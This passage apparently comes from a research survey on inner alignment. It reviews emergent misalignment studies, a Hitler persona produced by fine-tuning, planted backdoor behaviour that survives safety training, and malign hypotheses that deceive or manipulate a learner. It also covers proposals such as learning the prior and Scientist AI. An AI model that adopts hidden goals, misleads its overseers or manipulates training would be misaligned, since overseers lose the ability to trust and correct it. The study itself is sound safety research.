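Changing the penalty on large parameters in one 14-billion-parameter model, or restricting updates to a few dimensions, altered the slopes by at most 0.13. Restricting updates to three consecutive layers had a larger effect. When the researchers trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they updated only the earliest three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Updating the last layers gave a lower slope than updating the earliest ones in all ten pairs of domains they tested for unsafe advice.

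Suppose α is −1 in both cases. If half of the model's medical answers are unsafe, about 16 percent of its do-it-yourself answers will be unsafe with either slope. If 90 percent of its medical answers are unsafe, the figure is 42 percent with the steeper slope and 30 percent with the shallower one. The training examples and the in-domain behaviour are the same, so the difference comes from the learner. A developer can therefore change this inductive bias without changing the data. But the method doesn't work for every behaviour, since excessive flattery spread to other domains at nearly the same rate whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained.

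### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Replications in 2026 confirmed the effect but suggested that it is less universal than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate of 20 percent came from eight questions selected after testing because the models' answers to them were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein also wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and compared how models fine-tuned on insecure code and models fine-tuned on secure code completed them. One of the sentences was about what the writer would do after a betrayal. A model fine-tuned on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

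Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both random seeds they tried, and each of those two had over 200 billion parameters. The effect tended to appear late in training. In five of seven affected runs, they could stop training when the model had learned at least 90 percent of the insecure coding task but was not yet significantly worse than its secure counterpart on the unfinished sentences.

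Early stopping looks less promising in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments. Shorter training made unsafe behaviour spread less, but mainly because the model learned less in the training domain. The choice of domain may explain part of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misbehaviour was harder to separate from the task when they trained on medical data, which is closer in meaning to the questions about harm.

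In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that within a single fine-tuned model too, answers tended to be less malicious on prompts further from the fine-tuning data. They used the models' internal activations, recorded before fine-tuning, to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the centre of that data. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. They report the layer with the strongest correlation, which slightly overstates the result, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

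They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. Advice generally caused more misalignment than code, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent when the data were in the less effective format. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of data did not share a single internal direction for misalignment, contrary to what Soligo and colleagues had argued in earlier work. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated (−0.04). So the "general solution" may differ for each kind of dataset.

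Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. When the lengths were equalised, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the effect as still contested and introduces a benchmark that pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies how far a behaviour spreads beyond the context in which a model learned it, and relates this spread to the difference between the model's default persona and the one brought out by that context.

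Attempts to remove the effect have produced behaviour closer to the conditional kind that worries Hubinger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three mitigations that developers use in production. With these mitigations, misalignment appeared only in response to certain contextual triggers, and was less frequent when triggered. Nobody had deliberately installed the triggers, and some were entirely harmless prompts. However, the harmful behaviour originally came from the training data, and a response to a trigger does not show that the model is waiting for an opportunity.

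### A persona from scattered facts

Training examples that are each harmless can together produce a harmful model. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described several cases of what they called "weird generalization". In one, they fine-tuned a model on answers that were each innocuous but together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed extreme views. The questions that revealed this were outside the fine-tuning distribution. A filter that examined these answers one at a time would have found nothing wrong with them.

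The model had not necessarily adopted Hitler's goals. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. They conclude that it tends to bring up Hitler in any context rather than consistently playing him.

Graham and colleagues tested such models more generally with 175 short questions that were clear and either important or easy to answer. They asked each question 20 times and had another language model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 equally common positions per question. A model fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and gave five incompatible answers when asked to describe itself. Its score on a school mathematics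 test had also fallen by 16 percentage points, so general damage may account for some of its inconsistency.

A malign hypothesis gives up present opportunities for later ones, so its goal must stay the same from one answer to the next. These models frequently produce malicious answers, but they show little sign of having such a consistent goal.

### Are errors systematic or incoherent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a similar question about errors in general. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

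error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose error comes entirely from variance scores 1.

The researchers tested three commercial models from 2025 and the open Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. These came from standard benchmarks, not i.i.d. samples of the models' training data. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true across attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain it. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though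 the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to copy the steps of a simple optimiser as it searched for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers built in the optimisation by choosing what the transformers would imitate. The test was also not strictly i.i.d., because each transformer's own outputs determined its later inputs.

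Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced systems are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that optimisers of a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. This is another counting argument, but training doesn't pick a dynamical system at random. They acknowledge that systematic error could dominate if developers specify the training objective badly.

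Graham and colleagues object that error-incoherence can rise when a model becomes more consistent. On a multiple-choice question, it is roughly

(share of answers that differ from the model's commonest answer) / (share of answers that are wrong).

A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, and one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and is right once scores 0.125. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them and gets each of the others right eight times out of ten. Ten of its answers differ from its most common answer to the question and 60 are wrong, so it scores 10/60, or about 0.17. A larger model always gets five questions right and gets each of the others right nine times out of ten. Only five of its answers differ from its most common answer, but those are also its only errors,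 so it scores 1.

Graham and colleagues examined three model families and found that, on the hardest fifth of a general knowledge test, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest by four more conventional measures. This is compatible with the original measurements, because as models grow, they can answer more consistently overall while a larger share of their remaining errors is random. Hägele and colleagues say that their measure is relative, so it isn't evidence that larger models behave more erratically.

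Neither approach would reliably detect a malign predictor. The rare, random catastrophes of Kokotajlo's hypothetical policy would count as pure variance, so the policy would look completely incoherent even though it had a single goal. A model that behaves malignly only on one kind of input would show no errors on a benchmark that lacked that input.

### What nobody has observed

No published experiment seems to have found a malign optimiser that arose from supervised training on i.i.d. data without being planted. Emergent misalignment comes closest, but its training examples are deliberately harmful or suggestive, its tests use inputs from outside the fine-tuning distribution, and the resulting models don't appear to predict well as a means to another goal. Hubinger and others showed in 2024 that conditional behaviour they had planted in language models could survive later safety training,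 but this doesn't show whether such behaviour would arise without being planted. The 2026 incidents in which agents trained by reinforcement learning attacked outside computer systems don't test the i.i.d. claim, because an agent's actions help determine which inputs it receives.

The lack of known examples of malign predictors trained on i.i.d. data is only weak evidence that such training is safe. Few experiments have tested for one, and developers' ordinary tests would miss one that failed rarely enough.

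A suitable experiment would start with a large, fixed pool of questions with known answers. Many would mention who will use the answer and what depends on it, so that a network could learn about consequences. Each question would be paired with a version that has the same correct answer but much lower stakes. For example, both might ask for the same dose calculation, one for a patient and the other for a classroom exercise. The researchers would randomly assign questions to training or testing, so that nothing in a question would indicate which set it was in. They would train many networks from different seeds on correct answers only.

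They would then compare errors on the high-stakes and low-stakes questions in the test set. With 100,000 pairs and an ordinary error rate of 1 percent, each group would contain about 1,000 errors. If errors were independent, the two totals would typically differ by around 45 by chance. An excess of 150 errors on the high-stakes questions would therefore be unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have an innocent cause, such as more complicated wording. The researchers would need to check whether the extra errors pushed events in a consistent direction across unrelated subjects.

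The researchers would also have to look inside the network. If they could find where it represented the consequences of an answer, they could alter that representation with the kind of intervention that revealed look-ahead in the chess network. An honest predictor should give the same answer, because the correct answer doesn't depend on its consequences. A network that changed its answer to bring about a particular outcome would be much stronger evidence of malign optimisation than any pattern of errors. To test their methods, the researchers could include some networks in which they had planted such behaviour.

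If 300 training runs produced no malign network, the researchers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 percent of such runs do, provided that their methods would have recognised one. Error counts alone would not be enough to recognise one, because a network that gave a harmful answer to one high-stakes question in 10,000 would add only about ten errors to the expected 1,000, which is well within the range of chance.

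## Can a learner be given a better prior?

Since tests can miss a malign model, some researchers have tried to change the learner's prior so that training is less likely to favour one. Christiano's version of this idea follows from his explanation that malign hypotheses gain weight because the agents inside them use a better prior than the learner does. If the learner's prior were equally good, predicting through such an agent would have no advantage.

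In the earlier example, the direct program took 1,000 bits to specify and the route through the agent took 700, of which 100 specified the agent. If the designers give the learner the agent's prior from the start, the direct program takes 600 bits and the route through the agent still takes about 700, so the direct program has about 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. For the route through the agent to outweigh it again, the agent would have to improve on the new prior by more than 100 bits.

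In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen asked whether a second malign model would beat the first, a third would beat the second, and so on. Christiano saw no reason to expect this, because the first malign model wins only by replacing a bad prior with a better one. He wants the learner to be "epistemically competitive" with any agent inside its hypotheses. For instance, if the agent gains by concentrating on situations where important decisions are made, the learner should also take into account that its decisions matter more there.

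Nobody knows how to write down such a prior. Christiano therefore proposed learning it from people.

### Learning the prior, step by step

In the simplest version of his proposal, people study all the old cases before forecasting new ones. The full version is for a dataset D of billions of old questions x with known answers y, too many for anyone to read. A second set, D*, contains new questions, such as what will happen in the coming years.

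People get some background text, Z, instead of the whole of D. In Christiano's post, Z might contain a few forecasting models, some important assumptions about the world, and estimates of various quantities. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing any data, which gives Prior(Z). They also assume Z is true and judge how likely each answer y to a question x is, which gives P(y | x, Z).

It would take far too long to ask people about every question in D, so a network f(y | x, Z) learns to predict the second kind of judgement. A search then looks for the text Z* that maximises

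log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over all the pairs (x, y) in D.

This is Bayes' rule with logarithms. The first term is high if the text is plausible, and the second if the text would have led people to answer the old questions correctly. Nobody has to consider more than one old question at a time. Finally, people use Z* to forecast answers to a random sample of D*, and a network trained on their forecasts answers the rest.

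Charlie Steiner asked what would stop f from storing facts about D, which would make Z mostly unnecessary. Christiano replied that f learns only what a person would say after reading Z and is never trained on the correct answers in D, so storing extra facts would not lower its loss. Whatever the system learns from D therefore has to go into Z, where people can judge it.

### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes described a simplified version of the proposal, called *imitative generalisation*, with an example about dog breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs happens to be on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network trained in the usual way might learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky, because this fits the labelled photographs as well as the dog's appearance does. People would find it much more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog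 that looks like a wolf, even if they had never heard of the breed.

Suppose people give the wolf description a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the snow rule 1 in a million. The table shows each text's total score, using natural logarithms, if people using that text give every correct label the stated probability.

| Background text | Probability given to each correct label | Score on 100 photographs | Score on 200 photographs |
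|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies look like wolves | 95% | −12.0 | −17.2 |
| White ground means husky | 95% | −18.9 | −24.1 |
| White ground means husky | 99% | −14.8 | −15.8 |

If both texts fit the photographs equally well, the wolf description stays 6.9 points ahead however many photographs there are. If the snow rule fits slightly better, it overtakes the wolf description after about 170 photographs. So the human prior mostly helps to choose between texts that fit about equally well.

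*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review of the proposal, points out that the formula selects a single most probable text. For a Bayesian learner, relying on one hypothesis is much riskier than averaging over many. Christiano meant Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people each infected person infects. But the review found no concrete description of the method that amounted to more than picking the most probable text.

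### What the network still has to do

As in the simplest version, people apply the lessons to the new set by using Z* to label a random sample of its photographs, including huskies on grass. The network only has to extend those labels to the rest.

The search for Z is less straightforward because it looks for the text with the highest score rather than drawing texts at random. It will therefore tend to find texts whose plausibility or predictive success the networks overestimate. Christiano proposes to keep training f on the current Z while the search continues. This should correct these errors, provided people can still judge the texts the search finds.

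Christiano acknowledged that rare failures in the last step would still need another remedy, but argued that without a method of this kind, developers would not even know which answers to train for. If his method worked, a network that had learned to mislead people on every question they couldn't check would no longer fit the training data, though one that misled them once in a billion questions still might.

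### Can people judge a library?

A few pages of text can't contain everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano therefore suggested that Z could be as large as a library, with another network producing it piece by piece. People would use Z with the help of *amplification*, in which copies of a model answer smaller parts of a question, or *debate*, in which two models argue and a person decides which is right.

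People might need only a small part of the library to answer any one question. To classify a photograph of a fluffy dog, for instance, they could skip everything about dachshunds. Prior(Z) is harder to estimate, because it is the probability that the whole library is true. One statement that is certainly false reduces it to zero. A thousand independent statements, each 99 percent certain, are all true with a probability of about 0.00004. If they all followed from the first statement, the probability would be 0.99. Prior(Z) therefore depends on how the statements are related, and nobody can keep track of thousands of them at once.

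*Notes on Learning the Prior* recounts a 2022 discussion of this difficulty among Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. A network that produces text can often change one sentence into another in tiny steps, which undermines the hope that each statement depends on only a few others. Irving's example begins with a sentence about huskies looking like wolves and, after many slight rewordings, ends with one about ripe tomatoes being red. Each sentence is closely related to many neighbours, and there is no obvious place to divide them into separate groups.

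Another hope is that people could judge statements in pairs and combine the results. A four-sided die shows why this can fail. Consider these two sets of events:

| Events | Probability of each event | Probability of each pair | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

All the pairs have the same probability, but in the second set the three events can't happen together. A dishonest debater could use the pairs to argue that an impossible combination is fairly likely. Judging three statements at a time doesn't solve the problem, because similar examples exist for larger groups. Irving and Shah thought one would have to understand when such shortcuts fail and leave a safety margin, but nobody seems to have worked out how large it should be.

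### Competing with an ordinary network

The method also has to compete with ordinary training. Christiano acknowledged from the start that finding Z might be much harder than fitting a network directly to D, and that learning to predict people's answers for any Z might be harder than learning a single set of answers. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve these problems unless doing so proved impossible.

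About a year later, he was less optimistic. He wrote that a trained network's parameters are already a compressed summary of D, and that Z has to be about as useful as that summary. He therefore expected Z to be roughly the size of the network and to look "quite a lot like" its parameters, which might only restate the original problem. Irving also considered this a likely outcome.

In that case, Z could be a neural network with written notes about what its parts do. People would use the notes to reason about a new photograph, and Prior(Z) would measure how plausible the notes were, given the network's structure. For example, the notes might mislabel a snow detector as a husky detector. That label would fit the old photographs perfectly, but a person could see that the detector ignored ears, tails and fur. Barnes compared this approach to "microscope AI", a proposal to study what a trained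 network has learned and use that knowledge without running the network.

No published test of the complete method seems to exist. In 2021, Barnes said on the podcast AXRP that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right. The discussion in 2022 was theoretical. *Notes on Learning the Prior* ends with the open question of whether it would be better to work directly on extracting human-readable knowledge from ordinary networks. Much of the proposal's success would depend on tools for doing this anyway.

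### The imitator has a prior too

Even if people could read and judge Z, the network that imitates them would still have its own inductive bias. ESRogs had raised this worry about the simplest version. A commenter, wangscarpet, pointed out that two architectures trained on the same human labels would almost certainly give different answers to some questions, and that the difference could only come from the networks. Another commenter, Viktoria Malyasova, asked whether an image classifier trained with this method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Christiano said it would, for the same reason existing classifiers are.

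A commenter called Chantiel raised a more serious objection, asking how anyone could use the prior of ordinary machine learning, if it is malign, to learn a prior that is known not to be malign. A malign model that helped to produce or evaluate Z would have a reason to influence the result to keep its control through the new prior. Chantiel thought this could be avoided only if the model was too weak to hide anything in Z, or if people had tools good enough to verify that Z was safe. But a malign model would also try to make Z look safe to those tools.

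Christiano's requirement that all the knowledge go through Z limits this kind of influence, because a text that misleads people about the old questions gets a low score. But it doesn't limit falsehoods that affect only the new questions, unless people find them implausible. It also doesn't prevent the last network from imitating people almost perfectly as a means to another goal. Shah made this last point in the Alignment Newsletter, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* found no strong argument against it.

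The proposal is therefore no answer to Hubinger's argument about i.i.d. data. It targets the premise that the learner's prior is worse than that of an agent inside it, and it could greatly improve how a system generalises to new kinds of question. But it does so by turning every task into learning from i.i.d. samples, which is the setting Hubinger's argument addresses.

A better prior might not be enough even for an ideal Bayesian learner. In a comment on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Wentworth imagines a malign agent inside a hypothesis making a deal with a person in the real world. The two can't communicate, but each can work out what the other would do. The person produces a particular string of bits where the learner will see it, and the agent's hypothesis predicts the string perfectly. If the string has 100 bits and the honest hypothesis gives each bit a probability of 1/2, the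 malign hypothesis gains a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ over it. In return, the agent later manipulates the learner as the person wishes.

The malign hypothesis gains weight here because somebody has made it predict better than the honest one. A learner that had considered such deals in advance might assign the string a higher probability under an honest hypothesis too, since that hypothesis can include the person's plans. But nobody has shown how to build this into a prior. Wentworth counts this as an outer alignment problem, but Demski thinks malign priors need a solution whatever they are called.

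### Physics and the rules of observation

Kosoy proposed a more specific change to the prior. A hypothesis about the world needs both the laws of physics and *bridge rules*, which translate the state of the universe into what the learner observes. These rules include the many bits that locate the camera in Christiano's story. Kosoy had come to agree with Christiano that a malign simulation could make the bridge rules much shorter, because it explains why the learner is at a point where an attack would be useful.

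She therefore suggested using different priors for the two parts. A hypothesis about physics would get its weight from Solomonoff's prior, so it should be short but may take a very long time to run. Bridge rules would come from an "easiness" prior, which allows long descriptions but only simple computations. One would draw such a hypothesis as follows:

1. Choose a program h from Solomonoff's prior.
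2. Choose a number n from a distribution that often gives very large values.
3. Choose a random *finite automaton* with n states. This is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which state it is in.
4. Run the output of h through the automaton. The result is the predicted sequence of observations.

Kosoy argued that because the prior already allows for large automata, a malign simulation no longer gains anything by offering shorter bridge rules. She hoped to prove that two learners in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar conclusions under this prior, but she offered no proof in the discussion where she proposed the prior.

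Christiano had once considered something similar but found a problem with "giant" universes. A very short program can run all possible programs in turn. If complexity in the bridge rules isn't penalised, the automaton can then pick out whichever output fits the data, and the prior on physics has no effect. Kosoy replied that this complexity is penalised. Suppose picking out the output of an n-bit program takes a particular automaton with about n states. The probability that a random automaton with m states contains it is roughly m⁻ⁿ when m is much larger than n. For n = 100 and m = 1,000, that is about 10⁻³⁰⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, for writing the program directly.

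This answers the objection about giant universes, but the same arithmetic seems to apply to honest bridge rules. If reading a real camera requires a particular large automaton, and a civilisation can write its message where a small automaton can read it, the malign hypothesis might still have an advantage. The theorem Kosoy hoped for would have to rule this out.

Christiano also doubted that repairing the bridge rules would be enough. The prior might fail to make the anthropic update or use a poor programming language, for example, and he feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap. Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless, because if a prior gives too much weight to some kind of universe, the attackers it favours will have evolved in such universes. They will tend to share the bias and aim at the wrong targets, so the bias should reduce the weight of malign hypotheses and the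 true one in similar ways. Neither calculated how large the remaining malign advantage would be.

### A learner that looks for itself

In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory called *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which does without ordinary bridge rules. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy illustrated the problem with the usual approach using an AI system whose camera is covered with a towel, so that every pixel turns black. The system might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd, because covering one camera couldn't affect the whole universe. But for a learner that describes everything in terms of its own inputs, "all pixels are black" is a very short condition, and including it makes a hypothesis only a few bits longer.

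In the new theory, a hypothesis describes the universe without reference to any observer. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the hypothetical universe runs that code. It expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. If no part of the universe runs the code, the agent can more or less ignore that hypothesis. A hypothesis in which physics depends on the towel would have to specify one camera among everything in the universe, which would make it far more complicated.

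The "infra-Bayesian" part is a way of reasoning with hypotheses that are only partly specified. A Bayesian learner needs a probability for everything, but an infra-Bayesian learner can use a set of probability distributions and choose the action with the best worst-case expected result. Suppose a bet pays 10 dollars if the next bit is 1, and the alternative is a certain 4 dollars. A Bayesian learner that thinks the probability of a 1 is 1/2 expects 5 dollars from the bet and takes it. An infra-Bayesian learner that knows only that the probability is between 1/3 and 2/3 takes the 4 dollars, because the bet's expected value could be as low as 3.33 dollars. The learner's expected result is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case value as long as the true distribution is in the set.

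An agent that is part of the universe needs something like this, because it can't contain a complete description of a world larger than itself. The theory also requires the agent to be uncertain about what programs output. If the agent is already certain that a program outputs 4, then practically every universe counts as running that program under the theory, and the agent's search for its own code becomes meaningless.

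Physicalism rejects the premise that a hypothesis must include extra bits to specify the observer's location. A malign simulation was supposed to need fewer of these bits. Kosoy told Filan that the effect is "similar to having a better prior". But a simulation of the agent also runs its code, so physicalism can't by itself rule out that the agent is in one. One would still have to compare the complexity of the universes that contain simulators with that of the real one.

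Roughly speaking, such an agent can also never prefer a universe that runs fewer computations, so it must regard the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome, whereas many people can imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy considered this the strongest objection to the theory. About a year after publication, she said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically odd. She had also made little progress on the theory's other open problems by then.

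Both of her proposals concern ideal learners, and neither provides a way to train a neural network with the desired prior. In her discussion with Christiano, she suggested ways to consider several hypotheses at once. For example, for every prediction a network makes, one could train a second network to make the opposite prediction while still fitting the data. If the second network trained almost as quickly, or had parameters almost as small, people would know that the data did not settle the question. She said she was "nowhere near the solution".

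### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and others proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. Both parts would track their uncertainty. The system is supposed to be *non-agentic*, meaning that it explains and predicts but doesn't choose its outputs to affect the world. People could use it for research or to veto dangerous actions by other AI systems, much as in the earlier proposal by Bengio and colleagues.

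This approach is a challenge to the premise that a powerful predictor needs goals. The system is also meant to weigh many theories instead of relying on a single hypothesis. If it actually calculated the Bayesian posterior, it could not choose a convenient answer, because the data and the prior determine the correct probability.

However, real systems would have to approximate the posterior with trained networks. Even if the correct posterior minimises the training objective, training could stop at a network that optimises for something else but gives nearly the same answers, and the few cases where its answers differ might be hard to find. To rule this out, the designers would have to show that their training method doesn't produce learned optimisers. The name "non-agentic" describes what they intend to build and isn't evidence that they have built it.

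A predictor with no goals could still have a malign prior. Its theories might include agents who want to influence its answers, and it would report their predictions faithfully, like Matolcsi's honest oracle. Scientist AI therefore needs a good prior over theories as well as a training process that produces no hidden goals.
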